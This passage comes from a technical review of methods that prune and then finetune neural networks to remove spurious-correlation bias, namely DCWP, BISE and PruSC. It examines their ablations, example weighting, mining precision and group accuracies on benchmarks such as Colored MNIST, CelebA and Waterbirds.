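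Once the mask is fixed, DCWP finetunes all surviving weights from their pretrained values. It uses the same full, biased training set from which the network learned its bias, but oversamples the mined examples. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, that set has 54,509 bias-aligned and 491 bias-conflicting images.

λ_up determines how much bias remains after reweighting. Park and colleagues set it to 30 when finetuning on this dataset. Taken literally, the formula gives the mined images 30/31, or 97%, of the total weight. With ten digits and ten colours, 90% of the images in an unbiased set would be conflicting, so perfect mining would give conflicting images slightly too much weight. This would encourage a reverse shortcut, though a mild one with ten classes. But Park and colleagues implement the weighting by oversampling. If that means drawing each mined image 30 times as often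 as each other image, conflicting images would make up only about 21% of the draws, and colour would remain a useful predictor during finetuning.

The second part of the loss is an *alignment loss*, a form of contrastive learning applied to the encoder's outputs. It pulls each mined example towards the other examples of its class. It also pulls bias-aligned examples towards mined examples of the same class and pushes bias-aligned examples apart. Without this loss, red 3s would cluster because they are red, far from a green 3.

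Park and colleagues quantify this for an idealized linear encoder before training. With p = 0.95 and 15 spurious features, two training examples of the same class have an expected cosine similarity of 0.82. The expected similarity between a training example and an unbiased test example of the same class is 0.06.

### The ablation on Colored MNIST

Park and colleagues' ablation on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images is the most useful experiment for judging the finetuning stage. They deliberately used plain stochastic gradient descent, which lowers the ERM baseline from 81.73% in their main comparison to 43.10% and leaves more room for improvement.

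| Pruned? | Loss used to update the weights after pretraining | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | None (ERM baseline) | 43.10% |
| Yes | Ordinary cross-entropy | 50.29% |
| No | Reweighted | 73.20% |
| No | Reweighted and alignment | 79.28% |
| Yes | Reweighted | 84.79% |
| Yes | Reweighted and alignment | 87.96% |

The networks with 50.29% and 84.79% accuracy both learned their masks with the reweighted loss. They differ only in the loss used to retrain the surviving weights, which changes accuracy by 34.5 points. Using mined examples to choose a mask therefore helps little if the network is then trained on the biased data in the ordinary way.

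The 84.79% network also shows that the surviving connections were good enough, because the same kind of mask, from the same pretrained weights, supports a much better classifier than the one ordinary cross-entropy produced.

Pruning clearly helps, but less than reweighting. With the reweighted loss, the pruned network beats the unpruned one by 11.59 points, and by 8.68 points when both also use the alignment loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, the pruned network is only 7.19 points above ERM. Reweighting without pruning gains 30.10 points, so reweighted finetuning is the better choice if only one of the two steps is possible.

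The ablation could overstate the benefit of pruning for two reasons. First, learning the mask adds 2,000 steps of training on the reweighted data that the unpruned networks don't get, even though those steps change only the scores. Second, the ablation doesn't test a random mask that keeps the same number of weights. Part of the 11.59 points could therefore come from the network being smaller, and so less able to memorize the exceptions, rather than from which weights the mask removes.

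### Whether 50.29% means relearning

The ablation does not report the subnetwork's accuracy between pruning and finetuning, so the 50.29% could mean either that finetuning restored a bias pruning had removed or that pruning had removed little of the bias in the first place.

Plots of the encoder's outputs support the relearning explanation. Park and colleagues plotted the outputs for unbiased test images using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points close. The points were arranged by colour after pretraining but by digit after pruning, although the surviving weights had not changed. The mask had evidently reduced colour's influence on the encoder before any finetuning.

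But the plots are for a different setting, Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, and for the complete method rather than the variant that scored 50.29%. They also give little evidence of how strongly colour still affects the predictions. Points can cluster by digit in a two-dimensional plot even when a classifier can recover the colour from a direction the plot doesn't show. Nahon and colleagues' bias head still recovered some colour from subnetworks that were far more accurate than the dense network.

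Relearning is therefore the more likely explanation, but it has not been proven. Either way, the practical lesson about the loss holds, because ordinary cross-entropy left the network heavily biased even though the same mask allowed a better solution.

### CelebA and weight resetting

The benefit of pruning also shows up on photographs. Park and colleagues compared the complete method with its unpruned version on CelebA.

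| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.02% | 97.80% |
| Reweighted and alignment losses, unpruned | 67.85% | 95.89% |
| Just Train Twice | 76.80% | 93.98% |
| DCWP, pruned | 79.30% | 94.50% |

Just Train Twice trains a second network with extra weight on the first network's mistakes. Park and colleagues' finetuning scores nine points below it on worst-group accuracy without pruning and 2.5 points above it with pruning. The pruning mask raises worst-group accuracy by 11.45 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.39 points. As on Colored MNIST, finetuning alone provides most of the improvement over ERM (20.83 of 32.28 points), though pruning contributes a larger share here.

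Park and colleagues compared DCWP with the lottery ticket approach on Colored MNIST. They learned a mask with their debiased loss, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrained for 3,000 steps. This variant performed considerably better than ERM but worse than DCWP, which finetuned the pretrained weights for only 1,000 steps.

One plausible reason is that a reset network has to repeat the early phase of training, in which it learns colour before shape. However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of the reset. Park and colleagues describe the variant as modular risk minimization with a different loss for the mask search. If the variant also kept that method's ordinary loss for retraining, some of the gap would come from the loss, which made a 34.5-point difference in the ablation.

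Park and colleagues conclude that pruning and finetuning could debias large pretrained models without retraining them from scratch. Their largest network was a ResNet-18, so they did not test this on the large models where it would save the most computation.

### How accurate the mining has to be

Mining can fail through low *precision*, the share of mined examples that are bias-conflicting, or low *recall*, the share of all bias-conflicting examples that mining finds. Park and colleagues varied both by replacing their usual biased network with an ordinary ERM network stopped early. They used Corrupted-CIFAR10 with 1% bias-conflicting images and Biased FFHQ, a set of face photographs where the task is to tell young from old and the cue is gender. Its training set has 19,104 photographs of young women and old men, and only 96 of old women and young men.

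| Dataset and mining method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on bias-aligned examples | Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, usual | 85.97% | 74.89% | 91.68% | 35.99% | 41.56% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, early-stopped ERM | 19.71% | 79.53% | 94.33% | 29.75% | 36.21% |
| Biased FFHQ, usual | 30.61% | 31.25% | 98.85% | 60.35% | 79.60% |
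| Biased FFHQ, early-stopped ERM | 20.18% | 28.39% | 99.45% | 56.90% | 78.20% |

On Corrupted-CIFAR10, recall hardly changed, so the loss of about five points in unbiased accuracy comes mainly from lower precision. The loss is mild given that only 20% of the mined images are bias-conflicting. Such a set works far less well than an unbiased one, but its share of conflicting images is about twenty times that of the training data, so oversampling it still weakens the cue. The result was also above the 34.62% of disentangled feature augmentation, the strongest competing method on this dataset.

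On Biased FFHQ, the usual mining method has a recall of 31.25% and a precision of 30.61%, so it finds about 30 of the 96 bias-conflicting images in a mined set of about 98. The other 68 or so show young women and old men, who fit the bias, and oversampling the set repeats these images too. Even if the mined set carried nearly all the weight in training, gender would still predict age correctly about 70% of the time. Finetuning on such data cannot be expected to stop the network from using gender, and the final network is still about 38 points more accurate on bias-aligned faces than on bias-conflicting ones.

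Good mining matters more with pruning than without it. In Park and colleagues' ablation, training the auxiliary network with GCE instead of ordinary cross-entropy raised accuracy from 69.78% to 73.20% without pruning and from 74.80% to 84.79% with it. Pruning therefore added 5.02 points with cross-entropy and 11.59 with GCE. This makes sense because DCWP uses the mined examples both to learn the mask and to finetune, and finetuning cannot restore a useful weight that a bad mask has deleted.

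Later methods mostly try to raise precision. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) keeps a misclassified example only if its loss is well above the training set average. Jung and colleagues rank examples by *self-influence*, an estimate of how much an example's own loss would change if it were left out of training. On a fully trained network, this ranking's precision was mostly below 25%, because a bias-conflicting example, such as a seagull in a desert, still looks like the others in its class.

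Jung and colleagues therefore compute the score after five epochs of training with GCE, take the top 100 examples in each class, and keep only those that three separately trained networks agree on. The agreement step alone raised precision by 16.11% on average. They then briefly finetune an unpruned network on this small set and the remaining data, and report gains even for networks that had already gone through another debiasing method. They warn that examples wrongly mined as bias-conflicting can strengthen the bias when the loss amplifies them. This risk applies equally to DCWP.

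Fazla and Hashemi argue that early losses mainly reflect the cue, so they are a poor measure of how hard the bird itself is to recognize, a problem that would remain even if mining had perfect precision. They score the cue and the bird's difficulty separately, using one network that learns the background and a second that learns what the first misses, and select images with both scores. Ordinary training on the selected tenth of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. They train on this subset directly, without pruning, so it is unknown whether such a selection would also make a better finetuning set for a subnetwork.

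### Random masks and memorization

Oversampling a few hundred images can lead a network to memorize them, but Park and colleagues argue that this is unlikely while DCWP learns its mask. Each training step draws a new random mask, which often breaks any path through the network that recognizes one particular image, such as a green 3. Features that many images share have more paths, so they are less likely to be lost when the mask changes. The sparsity penalty is supposed to help by limiting how many weights remain.

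This argument covers only mask learning. Once finetuning starts, the mask is fixed and the weights change, so the same route stays available at every step. The Colored MNIST network has about 1.3 million weights before pruning, and unless the mask removes nearly all of them, the remaining weights can easily memorize 491 images. Park and colleagues regard pruning itself as strong regularization, so they use neither early stopping nor a strong penalty on large weights during finetuning.

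On Colored MNIST, memorization evidently did not prevent the network from learning the digits. In the main comparison, DCWP reached 93.41% unbiased accuracy with only 249 bias-conflicting training images, against 62.36% for ERM. Memorizing those images could not have produced DCWP's score, because the test images are new. The unpruned networks in the ablation also improved by 30 points or more without random masks, which suggests that brief finetuning on these simple images is fairly safe.

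Biased FFHQ is a harder test because it has about 30 correctly mined faces and its images vary much more. The low accuracy on bias-conflicting faces could come from memorization, from bias-aligned images mined by mistake, or from both. Finetuning the same subnetwork on all 96 known bias-conflicting faces would remove the mining errors. Comparing its accuracy on those faces and on new bias-conflicting ones would then measure the memorization.

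## Finetuning on the biased training set with a reweighted loss: BISE

DCWP has to guess which training examples are bias-conflicting, and on face photographs most of its guesses are wrong. Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), the method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, uses group labels instead. Both its mask search and its optional finetuning use the original biased data, with examples weighted to remove the link between cue and label, so it needs no unbiased training set. Its results show how well finetuning works when the groups are known but bias-conflicting examples are still scarce.

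### Masks on whole neurons

BISE gives each neuron or filter in the frozen encoder one score and removes those whose score falls below zero. All scores start at zero, so the search begins with the full network. The ResNet-18 for CelebA has about 11.2 million weights but only 3,840 scores. Removing whole neurons also reduces computation. On CelebA, BISE removes 67.6% of the weights and more than halves the computation per image.

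BISE trains the scores with the same objective as FFW's gates, a classification loss plus the mutual information between the cue and a bias head's prediction, but reweights the classification loss (L_r). The two terms have equal weight (γ = 1). De Moura Matos and colleagues argue that if the head predicts the cue perfectly, the mutual information is an upper limit on how much information about the cue the main classifier can use, so lowering it also restricts the classifier. They acknowledge that the head isn't guaranteed to be perfect.

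On biased data, the mutual information penalty may also remove digit features. At ρ = 0.99, a digit's shape predicts the background colour 99% of the time, so the head can use the shape to predict the colour. De Moura Matos and colleagues propose computing the mutual information only on bias-conflicting examples, where shape and colour disagree.

### The example weights

The weights in L_r are inversely proportional to how common each kind of example is. De Moura Matos and colleagues give bias-aligned examples the weight k₁/ρ and bias-conflicting ones k₂/(1 − ρ), and find the two constants from two conditions:

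- The weights average 1 over the training set. This means ρ · k₁/ρ + (1 − ρ) · k₂/(1 − ρ) = 1, so k₁ + k₂ = 1.
- In an unbiased set, where ρ = 1/C for C classes, every example has the same weight. This means C·k₁ = C·k₂/(C − 1), so k₂ = (C − 1)k₁.

Together these give k₁ = 1/C and k₂ = (C − 1)/C, and the weights are

aligned: 1/(Cρ), conflicting: (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)).

With ten classes and ρ = 0.99, an aligned image has a weight of 1/9.9 ≈ 0.10 and a conflicting one 9/0.1 = 90, so one conflicting image counts as much as 891 aligned ones. Aligned images make up 10% of the total weight and conflicting images 90%, as in an unbiased ten-class set.

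The weighted data are balanced, but their effective sample size is far below 60,000 images. This common measure is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The table shows it for BiasedMNIST.

| ρ | Conflicting images in 60,000 | Weight, aligned | Weight, conflicting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 0.101 | 90 | 741 |
| 0.995 | 300 | 0.101 | 180 | 370 |
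| 0.997 | 180 | 0.100 | 300 | 222 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 0.100 | 900 | 74 |

Such large weights also make training uneven. De Moura Matos and colleagues train the dense network in batches of 100 images, so 37% of batches would contain no conflicting image at ρ = 0.99, and 90% at ρ = 0.999. Most updates at ρ = 0.999 would therefore be small and based only on aligned images, but occasionally a single conflicting image would produce a very large update.

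CelebA needs a different formula because blond people are rare. It gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. With the group shares that Kirichenko and colleagues report, an image of a non-blond woman has a weight of about 0.57 and an image of a blond man about 25.

### Which part of the loss matters

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss separately on BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99, without finetuning any of the subnetworks. The dense network scores 88.9% in this setting.

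| Loss used to train the scores | Unbiased accuracy | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy and mutual information | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Reweighted cross-entropy | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Reweighted cross-entropy and mutual information | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Reweighting adds four to five points. The mutual information term hardly changes accuracy, though it makes the network smaller. The three-point gain from ordinary cross-entropy is surprising, since that loss rewards the use of colour. The gain may come partly from the choice of mask, because De Moura Matos and colleagues kept the mask that did best on an unbiased validation set.

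They also ran FFW with biased data in place of its usual unbiased set. The resulting subnetwork scored 80.6%, worse than the dense network. FFW has a bias penalty but no reweighting, which must account for some of the failure, but probably not all of it, because BISE without reweighting still reached 91.1%. FFW also gates individual weights, and this network has more than 2,000 weights for every BISE score, so FFW has much more freedom to fit the biased training data.

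### Accuracy before and after finetuning

For finetuning, De Moura Matos and colleagues keep the mask fixed and train all the surviving weights for 50 epochs on the biased training set. They use only the reweighted loss, without the bias head or its penalty. The figures below are unbiased accuracies, except for worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and the average over four groups on Multi-Color MNIST.

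| Dataset | Dense network | Subnetwork | After finetuning | Gain from finetuning | Removed by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.99 | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 2.0 | 20.9% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.995 | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% | 4.1 | 29.9% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.997 | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 5.1 | 35.0% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.999 | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% | 44.8 | 85.6% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.95 | 47.18% | 55.38% | 57.22% | 1.84 | 82.3% |
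| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.98 | 33.42% | 42.80% | 50.53% | 7.73 | 89.6% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.99 | 26.89% | 23.14% | 42.44% | 19.30 | 92.2% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.995 | 22.03% | 21.94% | 34.18% | 12.24 | 77.8% |
| CelebA | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 2.1 | 67.6% |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% | 10.3 | 17.1% |
| CivilComments | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% | 0.6 | 26.0% of neurons |

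Finetuning helps in every row, most where the frozen subnetwork was poor and only slightly where pruning had already worked. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.95, the gain of 1.84 points is about equal to the variation between runs.

At the two strongest bias levels of Corrupted-CIFAR10, pruning alone gave no benefit. At ρ = 0.99, the standard deviation of accuracy over three runs was 11.42 points for the frozen subnetworks and 0.36 points after finetuning. Finetuning brought good and bad masks to nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy before finetuning did not reliably predict accuracy after it.

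Other attempts to repair a frozen network have had mixed results too. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that identifies biased concepts inside a network and suppresses them without training. On a biased coloured MNIST, the method did not consistently help and sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy.

Unbiased data would probably have helped more than finetuning did. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.995, finetuned BISE is about 17 points below FFW, which used unbiased images and no finetuning. The dense networks in the two studies were similarly biased, so the BISE network probably contained useful object features too. Its mask may have deleted many of them, since BISE removed 77.8% of the weights and FFW removed less than a tenth of that share. Only about 250 of the 50,000 training images were bias-conflicting, so finetuning had few examples from which to relearn any deleted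 features.

On CivilComments, De Moura Matos and colleagues used the validation set to choose a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the 10⁻⁵ at which they began training the original network. At that rate the weights barely move, and worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Higher rates presumably did worse on the validation set, either because the network memorized the rare groups or because it relied more on the cue. The paper does not report accuracy at other rates, so it is unclear which of these happened or how bad the effect was.

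### Learning the digits at ρ = 0.999

The largest gain from finetuning, from 15.7% to 60.5% at ρ = 0.999, seems to come from learning new features. Neither BISE nor FFW found a mask at that ρ that did much better than chance, so the frozen network probably had few digit features to expose. At ρ = 0.997, the mask alone exposed digit features hidden behind the colour cue, and finetuning added only five more points.

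Finetuning, in contrast, can build features that the network lacks. The reweighted loss puts 90% of its weight on the 60 exceptions, so the network must learn digit shapes mostly from them. The result varied by 9.4 points between runs, which is unsurprising with so few examples, and was far below the 94.0% that Nahon and colleagues report for bias-contrastive and bias-balanced learning. When the first round of training has missed the useful features, pruning and finetuning seem to be a poor substitute for training differently from the start.

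Training a new linear classifier on the subnetwork's frozen features would test this. Accuracy near 15% on colour-balanced data would confirm that finetuning created the digit features, while accuracy near 60% would mean that it only made existing ones usable. The same test on the dense network would show whether pruning had deleted weak digit features along with the colour information, which is possible because the mask removed 85.6% of the weights.

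### Refreshing the normalization statistics

Some of the gain from finetuning may be largely unrelated to the bias. The BiasedMNIST network contains *batch normalization* layers, which subtract a stored average from each signal and divide by a stored measure of its spread. These stored values come from the dense network and no longer fit after pruning, which changes the signals' averages.

De Moura Matos and colleagues tried updating only these stored statistics during the mask search, with all trained weights still frozen.

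| ρ | Standard BISE | Updated statistics | Updated statistics, scale and shift | BISE and finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.995 | 92.2% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.997 | 90.8% | 94.0% | 90.1% | 95.9% |

Updating the statistics gives between 60% and 66% of the gain from full finetuning. The update uses neither the labels nor the example weights, since the statistics are averages over the images that pass through the network. Much of the gain from finetuning on BiasedMNIST could therefore come from repairing damage caused by pruning. The comparison is not exact, because the updates took place during the search and changed which neurons BISE removed.

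Also training the layers' scale and shift parameters removed the benefit at the two stronger bias levels, where accuracy was the same as or slightly below that of standard BISE. Training more parameters therefore does not always improve accuracy on biased data. For a pruned network with batch normalization, refreshing the statistics is a sensible first step because it takes little compute and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

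*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) describes another kind of repair, for language models. Its pruning objective includes a term for the difference between paired texts that differ in the group they mention. Each time the method deletes weights, it uses the same objective to calculate a correction to the remaining ones, so no separate round of finetuning is needed to compensate for the deletions.

### Two colour cues

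Multi-Color MNIST is the clearest case in which finetuning leaves the bias in place. Average accuracy rises from 60.3% to 70.6%, but the bias is still visible in the accuracies of the separate groups.

| Left colour | Right colour | Dense network | Subnetwork | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.2% | 88.8% | 97.5% |
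| Conflicting | Aligned | 30.3% | 44.5% | 71.1% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% |

When both colours are misleading, the finetuned network is right only 13.7% of the time. Its accuracy is 97.5% when only the left colour is correct and 71.1% when only the other is, so it still depends heavily on colour. Finetuning may also have restored some reliance on the left colour, since accuracy with only that colour correct fell from 97.2% to 88.8% after pruning and returned to 97.5% after finetuning. Better digit recognition could explain part of that recovery, but the bottom row suggests only a small part.

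The example weights explain much of this. De Moura Matos and colleagues give the four groups equal total weight, so each colour matches the digit in half of the weighted data. As in the ten-digit illustration, a model trained on such a mix can still lower its loss by using colour. In an unbiased set, both colours would conflict with the digit in 81% of images, but these weights give that group only 25% of the total weight.

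The reported average has the same flaw, because it also counts the four groups equally. If the two colours are independent of each other and each matches the digit 10% of the time, the groups make up 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% of the test set. Weighted by those shares, accuracy is 16.7% for the dense network, 19.2% for the BISE subnetwork, 27.3% for that subnetwork after finetuning, and 36.1% for the FFW subnetwork. De Moura Matos and colleagues report that BISE has a higher unbiased accuracy than FFW on this dataset, but on an unbiased mix of images FFW scores higher, even after BISE is finetuned. However, FFW had unbiased data for its mask search.

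De Moura Matos and colleagues list multiple biases as a limitation of their method and suggest that retraining may be the only way to handle them. Weights that match the ten-class case would be worth trying before that, although the group in which both colours conflict makes up only one training image in 2,000.

### How much colour information remains

The BISE subnetwork still encodes the colour cue despite its good accuracy. At ρ = 0.99, De Moura Matos and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to predict the background colour from the encoder's output, using colour-balanced data so that the classifiers could not infer the colour from the digit. Colour accuracy was 97.6% for the dense network and 82.1% for the BISE subnetwork, compared with 10% for guessing.

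The subnetwork recognizes 96.1% of digits in an unbiased test, even though most of the colour information is still available to its last layer. Pruning evidently reduced the influence of colour on the predictions much more than it reduced the colour information. Finetuning can easily make the subnetwork use that information again. The reweighted loss removes the incentive to do so, but it does not penalize or delete colour features.

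FFW's bias head recovered colour with only 15.74% accuracy at the same ρ. Some of the difference is probably real, because FFW used unbiased data and could remove individual weights. But the BISE classifiers were trained from scratch on a finished network, which is a more demanding test, and FFW's subnetwork has not been tested this way.

De Moura Matos and colleagues did not repeat the measurement after finetuning. Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing so in *CutClean*. They train a network with a mutual information penalty, remove the channels with the smallest weights, and finetune for ten epochs with the penalty still in place. Their datasets are balanced, so the attribute they want to hide does not predict the label.

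On Corrupted-CIFAR10, Magliolo and colleagues' finished network classifies 81.36% of objects correctly, and a linear head identifies the type of image damage with only 13.33% accuracy. The baseline's figures are 84.23% and 62.87%. Without the finetuning, they are 75.54% and 14.59%. Finetuning with a penalty can thus recover accuracy without making the cue easier to read. However, their procedure accepts only networks in which the head's accuracy stays below a set limit, and they did not try finetuning without the penalty. Recovering accuracy this way would also be harder on biased data, because the cue would help with classification.

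### Group labels, validation data and the missing dense network

The main BISE results use a group label for every training example. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried using the predictions of a network trained for one epoch as the cue labels. On BiasedMNIST, the resulting subnetworks were within half a point of those found with true labels. On CelebA, they reached 87.5%, compared with 89.7% with true labels, but the 87.5% comes from the three best runs. These subnetworks were not finetuned either.

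Finetuning may be more sensitive to wrong cue labels because of the large weights on conflicting images. At ρ = 0.99, BiasedMNIST has 59,400 aligned images and 600 conflicting ones. If 1% of the cue labels were wrong, about 594 aligned images would be treated as conflicting, and they would make up half of the heavily weighted images. Colour would then match the digit in about 55% of the weighted data instead of 10%.

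De Moura Matos and colleagues also use an unbiased validation set to choose which mask to keep on BiasedMNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. This choice has a negligible effect on CelebA but a large one on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy is 80.4% with the selected mask and 67.9% with the mask from the end of the search. They use the same validation data to select the best network from the 50 epochs of finetuning. If the network began to relearn the cue late in finetuning, this selection would hide it.

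The most important missing comparison is the dense network finetuned with the same reweighted loss. Without it, we can't tell how much of the final accuracy depends on pruning. In DCWP's ablation, reweighted finetuning without pruning provided most of the improvement, and the same could be true here. De Moura Matos and colleagues showed that random pruning and removing small filters never beat the dense network on BiasedMNIST, but they did not finetune those networks.

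Other dense networks had mixed results against finetuned BISE. On BiasedMNIST, bias-contrastive and bias-balanced learning scored 98.1%, 97.7% and 97.3% at the three weaker bias levels, equal to or better than finetuned BISE. On CivilComments, ordinary training with group weights reached 72.0%, nine points below finetuned BISE. Neither method starts from an already biased network, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask.

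Pruning might make reweighting more effective because it disturbs the network's fit to the training data, which could leave errors for the reweighted loss to correct. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that giving more weight to rare groups fails in networks large enough to fit all their training data, while discarding examples from the common groups works. Even after pruning, the CelebA subnetwork has about 3.6 million weights, probably enough to memorize the few blond men.

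The same finding suggests finetuning on a smaller, unbiased set instead. On BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99, keeping all 600 conflicting images and only 67 aligned ones would give an unbiased set of 667 images, all weighted equally. De Moura Matos and colleagues did not try this, although building such a set requires only the group labels they already had.

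## Finetuning on a clustered subset without group labels: PruSC

PruSC ("Pruning Spurious Correlations"), by Le and colleagues, tries to build a small, less biased finetuning set without group labels, whereas BISE needs group labels and finetunes on the whole biased training set. PruSC clusters the training images by how the biased network represents them and draws about a tenth of the data from the clusters. It uses this subset first to learn a mask and then to finetune the surviving weights. Of the pruning methods covered here, PruSC comes closest to finetuning a debiased subnetwork on a small balanced dataset.

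### Drawing a subset from the clusters

PruSC relies on the observation that a network trained with ERM produces similar outputs at its last hidden layer for images with the same cue. It divides these outputs into eight clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. A class dominates a cluster if at least 90% of the cluster's images belong to that class, and a cluster with no dominant class is neutral.

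PruSC chooses the same number of images for every class. For each class, it first takes all the hard cases, which are images in clusters that another class dominates, such as a blond man among non-blond men. It then fills the remaining places with equal numbers from each neutral cluster and each cluster that the class dominates, so that one large cluster of typical images does not fill the subset.

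How well this can work depends on how many bias-conflicting images exist. Le and colleagues' CelebA training set has 74,560 images and is much more biased than the usual one, because non-blond women make up 2% of it rather than 44%. The table compares it with two possible class-balanced subsets a tenth its size, calculated from the group counts.

| Data | Blond women | Blond men | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Gender points to the right hair colour |
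|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 18,417 | 1,102 | 1,558 | 53,483 | 96% |
| Random class-balanced tenth | 3,518 | 210 | 106 | 3,622 | 96% |
| Class-balanced tenth with every conflicting image | 2,626 | 1,102 | 1,558 | 2,170 | 64% |

Perfect clustering would make gender a far weaker predictor, but a set of this size would still be biased. The real subset presumably lies between the last two rows.

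Le and colleagues support the clustering step by measuring *purity*, the share of images that match the most common attribute in their cluster. With eight clusters, purity was 97.3% for gender and 97.0% for hair colour. The gender figure is weak evidence that the clusters follow gender, because the data are so biased that clustering perfectly by hair colour would give a gender purity of 96.4%. The accuracy of the finetuned network is better evidence that the subset is useful.

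### A contrastive loss for the mask

PruSC trains the mask on this subset with the loss

L = L_CE + α Σ π_i + β L_con.

L_CE is ordinary cross-entropy, the sum of the mask values π_i penalizes surviving weights, and L_con is a contrastive loss. The constants α and β scale the last two terms.

For each chosen image, the *anchor*, the contrastive loss uses two sets of other images. The positives belong to the anchor's class but to a different cluster, and the negatives come from the anchor's own cluster, whatever their class. With z for the anchor's representation, z⁺ for a positive's and z⁻ for a negative's, the loss is

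L_con = −Σ_i log [exp(z·z_i⁺/τ) / (Σ_p exp(z·z_p⁺/τ) + Σ_n exp(z·z_n⁻/τ))],

where τ is a temperature. The loss falls when the anchor moves closer to its positives and away from its negatives. If the anchor is a blond woman in a cluster of blond women, the mask has to remove weights that make her resemble the rest of that cluster and keep weights that make her resemble blond people elsewhere.

Restricting the negatives to other classes lowered worst-group accuracy, as did ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which ignores the clusters and pulls together all images of a class. Supervised contrastive learning raised average accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2%, probably because it also tightens the clusters that the cue has formed.

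PruSC then fixes the mask and finetunes the surviving weights on the same subset for two to five epochs, with cross-entropy alone.

### Results and the DCWP rerun

Le and colleagues compared PruSC with ERM, DCWP and group DRO. Group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, uses group labels to directly minimize the worst-group loss. PruSC and DCWP removed about half of the weights. The first four columns give worst-group accuracy.

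| Dataset | ERM | DCWP | PruSC | Group DRO | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, PruSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 49.7% | 73.2% | 89.7% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 59.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 89.4% |

On CelebA and ISIC, PruSC gains about 40 points with almost no loss in average accuracy, but on Waterbirds it gains only 7.6 points. These figures come from the later version of the paper, published in 2025. An earlier version gave 79.8% for PruSC on Waterbirds and 63.3% for ERM, so much of the apparent gain disappeared when the baseline improved.

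Le and colleagues say PruSC trails other methods on Waterbirds partly because some of them tune or retrain on the balanced validation set, which gives them unbiased data that PruSC does not use. In the earlier version, they also cited rare bird species that drop out of the subset. This is plausible, because the photographs come from a collection of 200 species and a tenth of the training set is about 480 images, or 2.4 per species. A shortage of conflicting images cannot be the whole explanation, because with 240 images per class, a subset containing all of them would have 184 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, and the background would carry no information about the class.

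DCWP did worse in these tests than in Park and colleagues' tests, which reported 79.30% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it scored below ERM. The rerun may understate DCWP's performance. The ERM network classified about 99% of its training images correctly, so Le and colleagues took the mistakes from earlier snapshots of it, which are a less precise source than the deliberately biased network Park and colleagues used.

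In a separate, more direct comparison of ways to find groups, Le and colleagues kept PruSC's contrastive loss but used an early snapshot's mistakes, instead of clusters, to define the groups and choose the subset. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 64.9%, compared with 89.6% with clusters and 84.8% with true gender labels and a group-balanced subset. These results don't show that clusters are better than labels, because the settings were chosen for the clustered version and the group-balanced subset can't exceed 4,408 images.

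### Accuracy before and after finetuning

The CelebA ablation uses a ResNet-18 and reports accuracy after masking but before finetuning, to separate the effects of the two steps. All finetuning used the clustered subset. The unbiased accuracy in the first row is the mean of the four group accuracies.

| Mask learned with | Finetuning loss | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
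|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | No finetuning (ERM) | 50.2% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| No mask | Cross-entropy | 78.9% | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| No mask | Cross-entropy and contrastive | 67.4% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 41.8% | 91.5% | 73.9% |
| Cross-entropy and contrastive | No finetuning | 43.7% | 89.6% | 74.4% |
| Cross-entropy and contrastive | Cross-entropy and contrastive | 67.7% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
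| Cross-entropy and contrastive | Cross-entropy (PruSC) | 89.6% | 90.1% | 90.5% |

PruSC's mask helps only after finetuning. Before finetuning, the subnetwork's worst-group accuracy is 6.5 points below the dense network's, and finetuning then adds 45.9 points. PruSC's mask would have looked like a failure if it had been tested without finetuning, whereas FFW and BISE mostly produced subnetworks that beat the dense network under that test.

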